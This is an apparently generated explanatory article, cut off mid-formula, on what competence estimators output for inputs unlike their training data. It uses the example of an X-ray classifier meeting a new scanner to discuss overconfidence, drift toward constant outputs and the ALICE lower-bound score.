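# What a competence estimator should output on inputs unlike its training data

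## What is a competence estimator, and when is an input unseen?

A competence estimator is a function that takes an input to an AI system and estimates how likely the system is to get that input right. Machine-learning systems need something like this because they otherwise answer every input. For example, a classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" will give a frog one of those two labels. Researchers have worked on models that can decline to answer since at least 1970, according to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021).

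The estimator also learns from examples. Its developers fit it to records of where the system was right and where it was wrong. These records provide evidence about similar inputs, but not about inputs from a source that nobody recorded. The estimator usually returns a number for those inputs anyway, and that number is its default output.

Suppose a clinic uses an image classifier to label chest X-rays as normal, pneumonia or collapsed lung. The developers trained the classifier and its competence estimator on images from one make of scanner. The clinic then buys a scanner from another manufacturer. The first image from the new scanner shows ordinary anatomy, but its contrast, sharpness and noise differ from anything in the training data. What should the estimator return for this image?

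### Competence and confidence

The definition of competence comes from Rajendran and LeVine (2019), in *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation*. It starts with an error function E, which compares the model's output on an input x with the true answer and returns a number, zero or larger. The user picks a tolerance δ (delta) that the error has to stay below. Competence at x is the probability that it does:

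competence at x = P( E(true answer, model's output) < δ, given x and the model )

The model counts as competent at x if that probability exceeds a second threshold, ε (epsilon). Suppose the clinic also runs a model that measures the width of lung nodules, and its radiologists accept errors under 2 millimetres. Then δ is 2 millimetres. If they want the error to be that small more than 95% of the time, ε is 0.95.

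Ordinary confidence, the probability that the predicted class is the true class, is a special case of competence. If E is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one, and δ is between 0 and 1, the error is below δ only when the label is right. The X-ray classifier's competence is therefore the same as its confidence. The nodule model's errors vary in size, so its competence figure means little without the tolerance δ. At δ = 0, no model is competent on any input, because no error is below zero. If the error function has an upper limit, a large enough δ makes every model competent on every input.

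The classifier's label for any particular X-ray is either right or wrong, so Rajendran and LeVine treat true competence at a point as a yes-or-no variable. The probability enters because nobody has the true label at the moment of use. This also means that nobody can check an estimator on a single image. The usual check is calibration, which Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, describe as a match between the confidence score and the true probability of a correct classification. For example, nine in ten of the images that score 0.9 should be classified correctly. This check requires labelled images of the relevant kind, and the clinic has none from the new scanner.

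Some estimators output the classifier's own highest class probability, and others are separate models. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) calls such a separate model an assessor. It predicts another system's score on an example before that system runs, and can do so using only the input and a description of the system. The paper cites work in which assessors predicted language models' success on more than 100 tasks better than the models' own confidence did. It also cites Kadavath and colleagues, who used language models as assessors and acknowledged that the predictions did not generalise well out of distribution. Being separate from the classifier does not protect an assessor here, because the new scanner is new to both.

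### Score, rule and fallback

The estimator produces a score, and a rule then uses the score to decide whether to answer or abstain, usually by comparing it with a threshold. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, write the two as separate functions. Their system returns the classifier's prediction if the score is at or above the threshold and otherwise filters out the input. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a similar division in language models, where the model first produces an answer and a confidence signal, then compares the signal with a threshold.

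Research traditions differ on the fallback, which is what happens after an abstention. In "learning to defer", according to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), the fallback is usually a human expert whose accuracy the researchers model explicitly; in ranking and recommendation, it may be a default ranking or no automated action. Rabanser's doctoral thesis on abstention, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), also includes using a stronger model or collecting more data, and gives the example of a car that slows down or stops in dense fog.

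Keeping the threshold and the score separate matters for the choice of default. A clinic that wants more caution about the new scanner can raise the threshold or lower the scores for that scanner's images, and either change may send an image to a radiologist. A higher threshold also catches images from the old scanner, but it leaves the score readable as a probability. Lowering the scores affects only the unfamiliar images, but it may give anyone who reads them a false forecast of failure. The right threshold depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with an abstention, which depends on the fallback. An abstention can do more harm at three in the morning, with no radiologist in the building, than at noon.

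### Coverage and selective risk

Two performance measures for a system with an abstention rule are coverage, the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk, its error rate on those inputs. The table lists ten X-rays from an invented morning at the clinic, in order of score.

| X-ray | Scanner | Score | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old | 0.98 | right |
| 2 | old | 0.95 | right |
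| 3 | old | 0.93 | right |
| 4 | new | 0.91 | wrong |
| 5 | old | 0.88 | right |
| 6 | old | 0.81 | right |
| 7 | new | 0.76 | right |
| 8 | old | 0.64 | wrong |
| 9 | new | 0.58 | right |
| 10 | old | 0.45 | wrong |

With no abstention, coverage is 100 percent and the risk is 3 in 10. With a threshold of 0.7, the system answers the first seven images and gets one wrong, so coverage is 70 percent and selective risk is 1 in 7, about 14 percent. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lowers coverage to 40 percent but raises selective risk to 1 in 4, because it removes three right answers and keeps X-ray 4, a high-scoring mistake on the new scanner. A threshold can help only to the extent that right answers score higher than wrong ones.

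Abstentions can also be mistakes. At a threshold of 0.7, the system abstains on X-ray 9, which it would have labelled correctly. Selective risk does not count such over-cautious refusals, and coverage drops by the same amount whether the system's label would have been right or wrong. Since each threshold gives its own selective risk and coverage, Jaeger and colleagues recommend comparing estimators by their selective risk averaged over all thresholds.

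### Three kinds of unseen input

A low score can have two causes. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where the model cannot recover the right answer in some region of the inputs, from novelty, where the input is too unlike the training examples. A faint shadow on an old-scanner X-ray might score 0.5 because the classifier got about half of many similar images right. An image from the new scanner might also score 0.5, but with no similar images to base the score on, and the threshold rule would treat both images the same way.

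Novelty is also a matter of degree. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of test images in steps, and a classifier's accuracy on them fell from 94 percent to 80, then 55, then 38. They see no clear step at which the images became out-of-distribution (OOD), that is, drawn from a different distribution than the training data. It is easier to establish where an image came from than how strange it looks. Whatever the clinic's new images look like, they belong to an unseen domain because the training data contain no examples from that scanner.

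The scanner is a case of a known task in a new setting. This is called covariate shift, where the distribution of the inputs changes but the relation between an input and its correct label stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the examples of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night, and a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain. In the clinic, whether the patient has pneumonia doesn't depend on which machine took the picture, and "pneumonia" is still one of the classifier's labels, so a right answer exists and the classifier is able to give it.

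Whether it will is an empirical question, and the medical evidence is mixed. *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* reports that breast-density models built on one manufacturer's images did significantly better on that manufacturer's images than on others'. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of sarcomas, researchers trained classifiers on slides from one scanner and tested them on slides from another. Accuracy dropped noticeably for four of the underlying models but not for two others. In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, a lung cancer model had AUCs of 0.870, 0.877 and 0.884 on slides from three scanners, a negligible spread. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) Moving a model between hospitals tends to change more than the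 scanner. In the chest X-ray and retina tests that Roschewitz and colleagues ran, the patient population and disease frequency changed along with the equipment.

A second kind of unseen input belongs to a class for which the model has no label. Suppose an X-ray shows a lung tumour and none of the three conditions on the classifier's list. Every label the classifier can output is wrong, and a sharper image or a more robust model would not help. Rajendran and LeVine define the error as infinite whenever the true class is not among the model's labels. The error then exceeds any finite tolerance, so competence is exactly zero. Adding a label for "something else" would change that by making a right answer available. The missing class can be close to the familiar ones or remote from them. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of a classifier for apes and bears that receives a meerkat, which is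 close, or a house number, which is remote.

Inputs can also be unseen because the task is new. Hodge and colleagues describe a hospital where a cleaning robot and a medicine-delivery robot work in the same building but receive different distributions of inputs because their jobs differ. In the clinic, staff might start sending wrist X-rays to find out whether a bone is broken. As with the tumour, none of the classifier's three fixed labels answers the question. A system with open-ended output, such as a language model, could well succeed at a task that nobody tested it on. But competence is relative to an error function and a tolerance, and the developers chose both for the old task. Until someone chooses new ones, the estimator has no definite quantity to estimate.

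Authors disagree on how much of this the term "out-of-distribution" covers. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detecting OOD images, reserves it for new classes and treats covariate-shifted images as in-distribution, on the grounds that the classifier should be able to handle them. A detector that followed this definition perfectly would accept the new scanner's images. Hodge and colleagues use the term for all of these cases. *TrustLoRA* (2025) sets a target that does not depend on the definition. The model should accept correctly classified inputs from known classes and abstain on misclassified shifted inputs and on all inputs from new classes.

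An estimate of zero is correct for the tumour, but for the new scanner it is a policy that may understate the classifier's competence. An estimator that has only a novelty score, which measures how unlike the training data an input is, cannot distinguish the two cases and has to use the same default for both.

### The candidate defaults

For an X-ray from the new scanner, the estimator could return any of the following:

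- The minimum, which is zero for every unfamiliar input; Rajendran and LeVine's own estimator, the ALICE score, leans this way by assuming no competence on OOD inputs.
- The base rate, meaning the average competence in the training data, say 0.85.
- Chance level, the share of cases that random guessing would get right, which is one third with three equally likely labels.
- An extrapolated estimate, which is whatever score the estimator computes when it processes the image as if it were familiar.
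- An explicit "unknown", or an interval such as 0 to 1, in place of a single number.

The scores in the table are extrapolated. If the three new-scanner images instead get the minimum score of 0 and the threshold stays at 0.7, coverage falls from 70 to 50 percent and selective risk falls from 14 percent to zero. The clinic avoids the mistake on X-ray 4 but loses the right answer on X-ray 7. If the three images get 0.85, the system answers all of them, with 80 percent coverage and one error in eight answers. A chance-level score of 0.33 leads to the same decisions as 0 at this threshold, though a doctor would read the two scores differently. Any fixed score between 0 and 1 puts all the new scanner's images on the same side of the threshold. Outputting the interval from 0 to 1 produces no decision without a rule for handling it.

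## What does an estimator output on unseen inputs if nobody chooses a default?

If the clinic's developers choose none of these defaults, the estimator scores the new scanner's images with weights it learned from the old scanner's images. Its output then depends on how neural networks behave away from their training data, and two well-known results about this seem to conflict. One is a proof that a common type of classifier reports almost full confidence in its answer once an input is far enough from the training data. The other comes from experiments in which networks' outputs moved towards a cautious constant value as inputs became less like the training data. Both results matter for competence estimators, whether they report the classifier's own confidence or are separate neural networks.

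### Why confidence can grow without limit

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved the overconfidence result for ReLU networks. Each layer of such a network computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds a constant, the bias, to each sum. It then applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer produces a score for each class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. With two classes, the probability of the leading class depends only on its lead g over the other score:

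confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

Now multiply the brightness of every pixel in an X-ray by a factor α (alpha) and let α grow. The image moves along a straight line, further and further from anything in the training data. The proof then goes as follows:

1. As long as no ReLU switches between its two behaviours, the network consists only of weighted sums, so the class scores are linear functions of the input. The switching points divide the space of all possible inputs into a finite number of these linear regions.
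2. Every region is convex, so a straight line that leaves a region never re-enters it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves.
3. In this last region, each class score is a slope times α plus a constant. The class with the steepest slope pulls ahead, and its lead keeps growing as α does.
4. As the lead grows, softmax pushes the confidence towards 100 percent.

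For example, suppose a classifier has only the labels "normal" and "pneumonia", and in the last region the score for "normal" is 0.7α + 0.4 and the score for "pneumonia" is 0.2α. Then "normal" leads by 0.5α + 0.4.

| α | Lead of "normal" | Confidence in "normal" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 71% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 80% |
| 5 | 2.9 | 95% |
| 10 | 5.4 | 99.6% |
| 20 | 10.4 | 99.997% |

The image contains no more evidence of healthy lungs at α = 20 than at α = 1. The theorem holds for almost every direction of movement from an input, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in a region. Classes hardly ever have identical slopes in a normally trained network.

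The usual fix for overconfidence is to divide all the scores by a constant, the temperature, but this only delays the problem. With a temperature of 4, the classifier in the example reaches 99.6 percent confidence at an α of about 42 instead of 10. Abstaining when confidence is low does not help either, because confidence passes any threshold below 100 percent as α grows.

The effect depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose scores fade with distance from the training examples, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. One architecture ends at certainty and the other at chance level, so a developer who chooses between them for other reasons also chooses a default.

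It is less clear how much this matters for real images. Pixel values have a maximum, so an X-ray at α = 20 would not be a valid image, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. They therefore tested images of random noise, scaling them up until a network was 99.9 percent confident. The median scaling factor was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits. They then forced the scaled images back into the valid range of pixel values. Depending on the training set, between 98.7 and 99.9 percent still received a confidence above 95 percent.

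### The drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested less artificial inputs and found a different pattern. As inputs became more unusual, the outputs tended to approach the "optimal constant solution", the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a standard classifier, this is the class frequencies in the training data. If 60 percent of the clinic's training images were normal, 30 percent showed pneumonia and 10 percent a collapsed lung, the constant is those three percentages. For a network trained with squared error to predict a measurement, it is the average measurement in the training data. Kang and colleagues describe the constant as a "backup default output".

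They tested this on eight datasets, one of them with two kinds of shift:

| Dataset | Training inputs | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs | the same kind of photographs with artificial corruptions |
| ImageNet (200 classes) | photographs | artistic renditions; sketches |
| OfficeHome | product pictures of furniture | photographs, clip art and art |
| BREEDS living-17 | some subclasses of each class | other subclasses of the same classes |
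| BREEDS non-living-26 | some subclasses of each class | other subclasses of the same classes |
| Amazon reviews | texts from one set of users | texts from other users |
| SkinLesionPixels | skin images from some countries | skin images from other countries |
| UTKFace | faces, for predicting age | blurred faces |

To measure the degree of shift, they trained a second, simple model to distinguish the training inputs from the unfamiliar ones. The shift score was the average probability this model assigned to an unfamiliar input being unfamiliar. A score of 0.5 means the model could not distinguish the two sets, and a score of 1 means it separated them perfectly. The higher the score, the closer the main network's outputs were to the constant. The trend appeared in image networks and in DistilBERT, a small language model, and for three loss functions.

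One of these loss functions trains networks to predict both a value and a margin of uncertainty around it. On unfamiliar inputs the predicted uncertainty rose, as the constant solution requires. This helps to rule out the simpler explanation that outputs just get smaller on unfamiliar inputs.

Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. For the Amazon reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone would move the average towards the constant. Kang and colleagues also point out that a batch made up of one narrow type of familiar image can get a high shift score even though the network handles it well. And the distances are averages over whole datasets, so individual inputs could still get very confident outputs.

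Their explanation begins with the features, the intermediate numbers that each layer computes from the input. Each layer's trained weights respond strongly to a few patterns that are common in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs match those patterns less well, so the weighted sums are smaller, and the shrinkage builds up from layer to layer. The bias terms stay the same for every input, so in the last layers they make up most of what remains and determine the output.

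Kang and colleagues tested both parts of this explanation. When they rotated digits or added noise to photographs, the features in the later layers shrank, and the pattern also appeared in a larger ImageNet network. They also computed what a network outputs when a late layer contributes only its biases, and it was close to the optimal constant. For a simplified type of network, they proved that the final bias depends on the labels of the training examples nearest the decision boundary. That bias matches the optimal constant if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

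This drift toward the constant had exceptions. On adversarial images, which are deliberately altered to cause mistakes, a digit classifier's features grew instead of shrinking, and its outputs moved away from the constant. The same happened when the researchers added speckled noise to the face images, although blurring the faces had produced the usual drift. The network predicted higher ages for the speckled faces, and Kang and colleagues suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, an unusual input can produce a confident answer whenever the thing that makes it unusual resembles a feature the network has learned to detect. The researchers say they cannot yet predict when the drift will occur or how far it will go.

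### How both results can hold

In the last layer, the lead of one class's score over another's is the sum of a part from the features and a part from the biases. Suppose the lead of "normal" on a clear X-ray is 3s + 0.4, where s is the size of the features relative to a typical training image. At s = 1, the confidence is 97 percent. If an unfamiliar scanner halves s, the confidence falls to 87 percent, and at s = 0.1 it is 67 percent. At s = 0, only the biases remain and the confidence is 60 percent, which matches the training set if 60 percent of its images were normal. If s grows instead, the confidence rises towards 100 percent. Hein and colleagues proved this for inputs scaled up without limit. Kang and colleagues measured the effect of ordinary shifts, which usually make s smaller.

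Hein and colleagues found both effects in a single network. Their normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 95 percent on familiar test images. The average fell to between 74 and 80 percent on four sets of unfamiliar photographs, including house numbers and classrooms. But it was 100 percent on noise images that the researchers had adjusted to raise the classifier's confidence while keeping the pixel values valid.

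The drift towards caution was also far from complete. With ten equally common classes, the optimal constant gives each class 10 percent, but the classifier's confidence stayed above 70 percent. The unfamiliar photographs belonged to none of its ten classes, so its true competence on them was zero. A threshold that accepted 95 percent of the familiar images would also have accepted between 67 and 78 percent of the unfamiliar ones. *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2018) reports a similar problem with inputs that do have a right label, such as dogs of breeds missing from the training data. Classifiers were less accurate on these and made extremely confident mistakes much more often.

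### Larger and newer models

Many current models are transformers, which differ from the networks in the proof and commonly use GELU, a smoothed version of the ReLU. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (*Exactness at Inference*, 2026) trained 15 small GELU networks to compute x² and found that the outputs of 14 grew without limit in both directions outside the training range. Smoothing the ReLU therefore does not remove the growth that the overconfidence theorem depends on.

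Layer normalisation, another standard part of transformers, does remove it. It rescales the numbers in a layer to a fixed average and spread, so making an input ten times brighter has little further effect. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved for infinitely wide networks that a single such layer keeps the expected output within a limit, however far the input is from the data. In their tests, small networks without the layer continued whatever trend they had at the edge of the training data, while those with it levelled off. This improved predictions on proteins larger than any in the training set, raising the share of variation explained from 31 to 50 percent. But limiting the scores does not guarantee caution, since a limit of 10 on one class's lead still allows a confidence of 99.995 percent.

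Layer normalisation could also interfere with the drift towards the constant. *GEODE* (2026), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, notes that vision transformers normalise the features just before the final classification layer, which makes their size nearly the same for every image. The features then can't shrink enough for that layer's biases to determine the output. Kang and colleagues still saw the drift in small networks with layer normalisation, so it may come about in other ways. Their result doesn't establish what happens in a large vision transformer.

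In some large models, small features cause a different problem by making unfamiliar inputs look familiar. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) examines a detector that judges how unfamiliar an image is by how far its features are from those of the training images. Halving the features of unfamiliar images in SwinV2, a type of vision transformer, made the detector classify every one of them as familiar. An estimator that relies on such a distance could therefore report high competence on an unfamiliar input because its features are small.

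Image classifiers can still be almost certain about deliberately constructed images in which a person would recognise nothing. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) found this in both an older image network and a vision transformer. The transformer was easier to fool, and further training with such images as an extra class gave only partial protection.

For ordinary unfamiliar images, an estimator's output depends a lot on how the developers trained the model. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared 56 networks with the same architecture and training images but different training methods. They tested how well 21 scores, including plain confidence, could separate familiar from unfamiliar images. Separation improved with accuracy up to 76 percent, the accuracy of the standard method, then got slightly worse. Some methods that raise accuracy, such as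 blending pairs of training images, narrow the range of the top class scores, and the scores for familiar and unfamiliar images then overlap more. A team that adopts one of these methods to gain a point or two of accuracy may change its estimator's default without noticing.

Models for tabular data also give mixed evidence. TabPFN is a pretrained model that takes a table of labelled examples and predicts the labels of new rows. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) gave it examples of x² for x between 1 and 2 and tested it on values up to x = 10. Even with the data converted to logarithms, which turns this curve into a straight line, TabPFN's predictions stayed within the range of the training values and were off by 85 percent on average.

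Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, argue that TabPFN and a similar model become less certain of their own labels when the data shift, and they built an alarm on this idea. Their proof that the alarm works covers only extreme shifts. They checked the proof's main condition on ten benchmarks and it held on none, although measurements on nine went in the direction the theory predicts.

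Language models have their own version of the drift, discussed later. For image models, none of these newer studies repeats Kang and colleagues' measurement of the distance to the constant, so it is uncertain how close a large model gets to it.

### What a competence estimator drifts to

A classifier that drifts towards its class frequencies usually looks cautious. With three equally common classes, its highest probability falls towards one third. A separate competence estimator is trained on labels that record whether the system was right (1) or wrong (0). Its optimal constant output is the system's accuracy in those records, so the same drift moves it towards that accuracy instead.

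Take a system that was right 92 percent of the time, and suppose that the estimator must give the same estimate c for every input. Its average squared error is

0.92 × (1 − c)² + 0.08 × c²

The expected squared error is smallest at c = 0.92, where it is about 0.07. At c = 0.5 it is 0.25, and at c = 0 it is 0.92. The usual loss for predicting probabilities also has its minimum at c = 0.92. Training therefore pushes the bias terms towards 0.92, and if the features of an unfamiliar input shrink, the estimate moves towards 0.92 too. This is the base-rate default from the list of candidates, but nobody has decided that average competence is a sensible guess for a new scanner.

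Kang and colleagues did not train any networks to predict correctness, so this is an inference from their results, but it fits a known weakness of such estimators. *Improving the Reliability for Confidence Estimation* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2022) points out that accurate systems produce very unbalanced correctness labels. For instance, one standard image network is right on more than 93 percent of CIFAR-10. An estimator that learns from such labels is likely to be overconfident about the system's mistakes unless its training corrects for the imbalance.

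The drift can raise an estimate. Suppose the estimator gives 0.55 to a blurred image from the old scanner, because it has learned that the classifier does badly on blurred images. An equally blurred image from the new scanner may not activate the features that signal blur, so its estimate could move up towards 0.92. With a threshold of 0.7, the system would abstain on the familiar image and answer on the unfamiliar one. The problem is worse for more accurate systems, because the default for unfamiliar inputs rises with accuracy on familiar ones.

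The records may also contain hardly any mistakes if the developers fit the estimator to the same images on which they trained the system. If the system is right on 99.9 percent of those images, the estimator's default would be 0.999. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) found a related effect in models that reconstruct scenes from images and rate their own confidence at every pixel. When the researchers trained the part that produces the confidence as far as its loss allowed, it was well calibrated on training frames but overconfident on frames it had not seen. Records from images that the system did not train on would give a more realistic base rate, but still one for the old scanner.

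A default of 0.92 is also hard to notice. Rocha and colleagues say that a network that falls back to a constant is in some respects more dangerous than one that outputs absurd values, because a plausible number raises less suspicion.

### Changing the default through the training target

Since the optimal constant depends on the training target, developers can change the default by changing the target. Kang and colleagues did this with a system that could name one of ten equally common classes or abstain. It earned +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained a network to predict the reward of each option and had the system choose the one with the highest predicted reward.

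A system that ignores the image and always names the same class is right one time in ten, so it earns

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

on average. The optimal constant is therefore −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, and a network that has drifted all the way to it will abstain. It doesn't have to drift that far. On an easy familiar image, the predicted reward of the right class is close to +1, and the system abstains as soon as the highest class prediction falls below 0, less than a quarter of the way to −3.5.

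Kang and colleagues compared this system with a standard classifier and an ideal system whose abstention threshold they had tuned on the unfamiliar data itself. They used four of their datasets: CIFAR-10, OfficeHome and the two BREEDS sets. All three systems earned similar rewards on familiar inputs. As the inputs became more unusual, the reward-predicting and ideal systems abstained more often, while the standard classifier almost never abstained. The reward-predicting system earned more than the standard classifier by a growing margin, and its rewards were much closer to the ideal system's than to the standard classifier's.

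The standard classifier was a weak baseline, though, because it had no threshold and nothing in its training ever made abstention the right choice. Under these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above 80 percent, so a classifier that abstained below 80 percent confidence would have been a fairer comparison. Kang and colleagues also say that their method is probably not the best one available. Still, the experiment shows that two networks with similar results on familiar data can have opposite defaults because of their training targets.

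Under the same rewards, the constant solution can be a label instead of abstention. Suppose 85 percent of the clinic's training images are normal. Always answering "normal" then earns an average of 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−4) = 0.25, which is more than abstaining earns. As images from the new scanner became less familiar to the network, the system would move towards answering "normal" for every patient.

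Something similar happens if the developers attach these rewards to a competence estimator and the only options are to accept the system's answer or abstain. If the system is right 92 percent of the time, accepting every answer earns 0.92 − 0.32 = 0.60 on average, so the default is to accept. Abstaining becomes the better default only if the penalty for a wrong answer is greater than 0.92 / 0.08 = 11.5. But with a penalty that large, it is also better to abstain on every familiar input where the system's competence is below 92 percent. The clinic would get a safe default on the new scanner, but also more abstentions on the old one.

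## How can an estimator be built to report minimum competence on unseen inputs?

An estimator can treat the clinic's old and new scanners differently if it also measures how familiar each image is. The ALICE score, which Rajendran and LeVine proposed along with their definition of competence, works this way.

### How the ALICE score works

Rajendran and LeVine split competence into two cases. Either the input comes from the training distribution ("familiar") or it doesn't:

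competence at x = P(familiar | x) × P(right | x, familiar) + P(unfamiliar | x) × P(right | x, unfamiliar)

"Right" here means that the error is below the tolerance δ. Developers can estimate P(right | x, familiar) from their training data, but those data contain no evidence about P(right | x, unfamiliar). Rajendran and LeVine therefore set that probability to zero, because they would rather underrate a competent model than overrate an incompetent one. What remains is a lower bound:

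competence at x ≥ P(familiar | x) × P(right | x, familiar)

Suppose the X-ray classifier is right 96 percent of the time on familiar images of a certain kind. If an image is familiar with probability 0.9, the lower bound is 0.864. The missing term is at most 0.1, so the true competence is no higher than 0.964. If the image is familiar with probability 0.01, the lower bound is 0.0096, but the true competence could be as high as 0.9996. So a score near zero is compatible with almost any level of competence.

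The full score breaks the familiar case down by label:

ALICE score = P(familiar | x) × Σ [1 if the error would be below δ with this label as the true one, otherwise 0] × P(label | x, familiar)

The sum runs over all the labels the classifier can output. Suppose it outputs "pneumonia" and the label probabilities are 0.04 for normal, 0.66 for pneumonia and 0.30 for a collapsed lung. If only the exact label counts as right, the sum is 0.66. A clinic that only needs to know whether a patient is ill might accept a mix-up between the two diseases, and the sum would then be 0.96.

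Rajendran and LeVine get the label probabilities by fitting a simpler model, such as a logistic regression, to the features in the classifier's second-to-last layer. They use this model instead of the classifier's own output because simple models of this type tend to be well calibrated.

### Turning a distance into a probability

To estimate P(familiar | x), Rajendran and LeVine fit a Gaussian to each class, using the features of the training images that the classifier assigned to it. They then calculate the Mahalanobis distance between a new image's features and the centre of each Gaussian:

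d = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Here x stands for the image's features, μ (mu) is their average in the class, and Σ (sigma) is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. If the features are uncorrelated, the formula measures each feature's deviation from its average in standard deviations. For example, suppose one feature has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. An image with the values 13 and 50 is at distance 3, while an image with the values 10 and 60 is at distance 1, even though the second image's raw values are further from the averages.

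The next step is to calculate what share of the training images are further from the centre than the new image is. Rajendran and LeVine do this for every class and use the highest share as P(familiar | x). With invented numbers for two X-rays, the calculation looks like this:

| | Old-scanner X-ray | New-scanner X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the best-matching class | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Share of training images further away | 0.50 | 0.001 |
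| Probability of the predicted label, if familiar | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| ALICE score | 0.48 | 0.001 |

The new-scanner X-ray gets almost the minimum, as intended. But the old-scanner X-ray gets only 0.48, so with a threshold of 0.7 the system would abstain on it too, even though it is an ordinary image. It is at the median distance for its class, so half of the class is further away.

Whether typical images score this low depends on which training images the developers compare them with, which the paper doesn't specify. If they compare an image only with training images of the same class, a typical image gets a share of about 0.5. If they compare it with the training images of all classes, most images from the other classes will be further away, and the typical share rises to about 0.95 with ten equally common classes or 0.83 with the clinic's three. Rajendran and LeVine found their scores fairly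 well calibrated, which fits the comparison with all classes better. Anyone who implements the score should check which comparison it uses, since the choice affects coverage on familiar inputs.

Either way, the share is the probability that a familiar image would be at least this unusual, not the probability that the image is familiar. If the clinic had never bought a second scanner, every image would be familiar, but some would still get low shares. The probability that an image is familiar also depends on how often unfamiliar images arrive, which nobody can learn from the training data.

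The score is therefore only roughly a lower bound. It can also be too high, because the zero has no effect when a distance-based detector mistakes unfamiliar images for familiar ones. In the *Mahalanobis++* experiments, this could happen when the images' feature vectors had small norms.

### What the ALICE experiment measured

Rajendran and LeVine trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and tested it on mixtures of CIFAR-10 images and images of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. They counted the classifier as competent on an image if the image's true class was among the classifier's ten labels, so it was competent on every CIFAR-10 image, even those it misclassified, and incompetent on every house number.

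They compared the estimators by mean average precision. For average precision, the images are ranked from highest to lowest score. Each image on which the classifier is competent gets a precision, which is the share of images ranked up to and including it on which the classifier is competent. Average precision is the mean of these values. A perfect ranking gets 1, and an estimator that gives every image the same score gets the share of competent cases in the mixture.

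| Share of CIFAR-10 images | Softmax confidence | ALICE without P(familiar) | ALICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.458 | 0.100 | 0.868 |
| 50% | 0.816 | 0.500 | 0.970 |
| 90% | 0.970 | 0.900 | 0.997 |

The familiarity term helps, but the gap between 0.500 and 0.970 exaggerates how much. In this test any of the ten labels counts as right, and their probabilities add up to 1. Without P(familiar), the score is therefore 1 for every image, and 0.500 is the share of photographs in the mixture. With it, the score equals P(familiar). The experiment shows that Mahalanobis distance can separate photographs from house numbers. Softmax confidence, which scores 0.816, is a more useful baseline than 0.500.

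The experiment also cannot show what is lost by reporting zero when the classifier could be right. The classifier has no label for house numbers, so zero is the correct estimate for every unfamiliar image in the test. Measuring the loss would require unfamiliar images that the classifier does have a correct label for, like those from the new scanner.

Average precision also depends only on the ranking. An estimator that gave 0.9 to every photograph and 0.8 to every house number would score perfectly without reporting anything close to the minimum.

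On familiar images, ALICE improved most on softmax confidence when the classifier was badly trained. With a well-trained network on CIFAR-100, ALICE's mean average precision was 0.978, against 0.975 for softmax confidence. With an overfitted version of the same network, ALICE scored 0.738 and softmax confidence scored 0.659.

### Reconstruction error instead of distance

The same lower bound works with other measures of familiarity. Pohland and Tomlin's *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (2024) keeps the Mahalanobis distance but uses logistic regression to convert it into a probability. Their *PaRCE* (2024), short for probabilistic and reconstruction-based competency estimation, replaces the distance with the error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a small set of features and then tries to rebuild the image from them.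 An autoencoder trained only on X-rays from the old scanner should rebuild those well and other images badly.

Pohland and Tomlin measure the average reconstruction error μ and its standard deviation σ for each class, using familiar images that they kept out of training. For an image with error ℓ, the estimated familiarity is

1 − Φ( (ℓ − 2μ) / σ − z )

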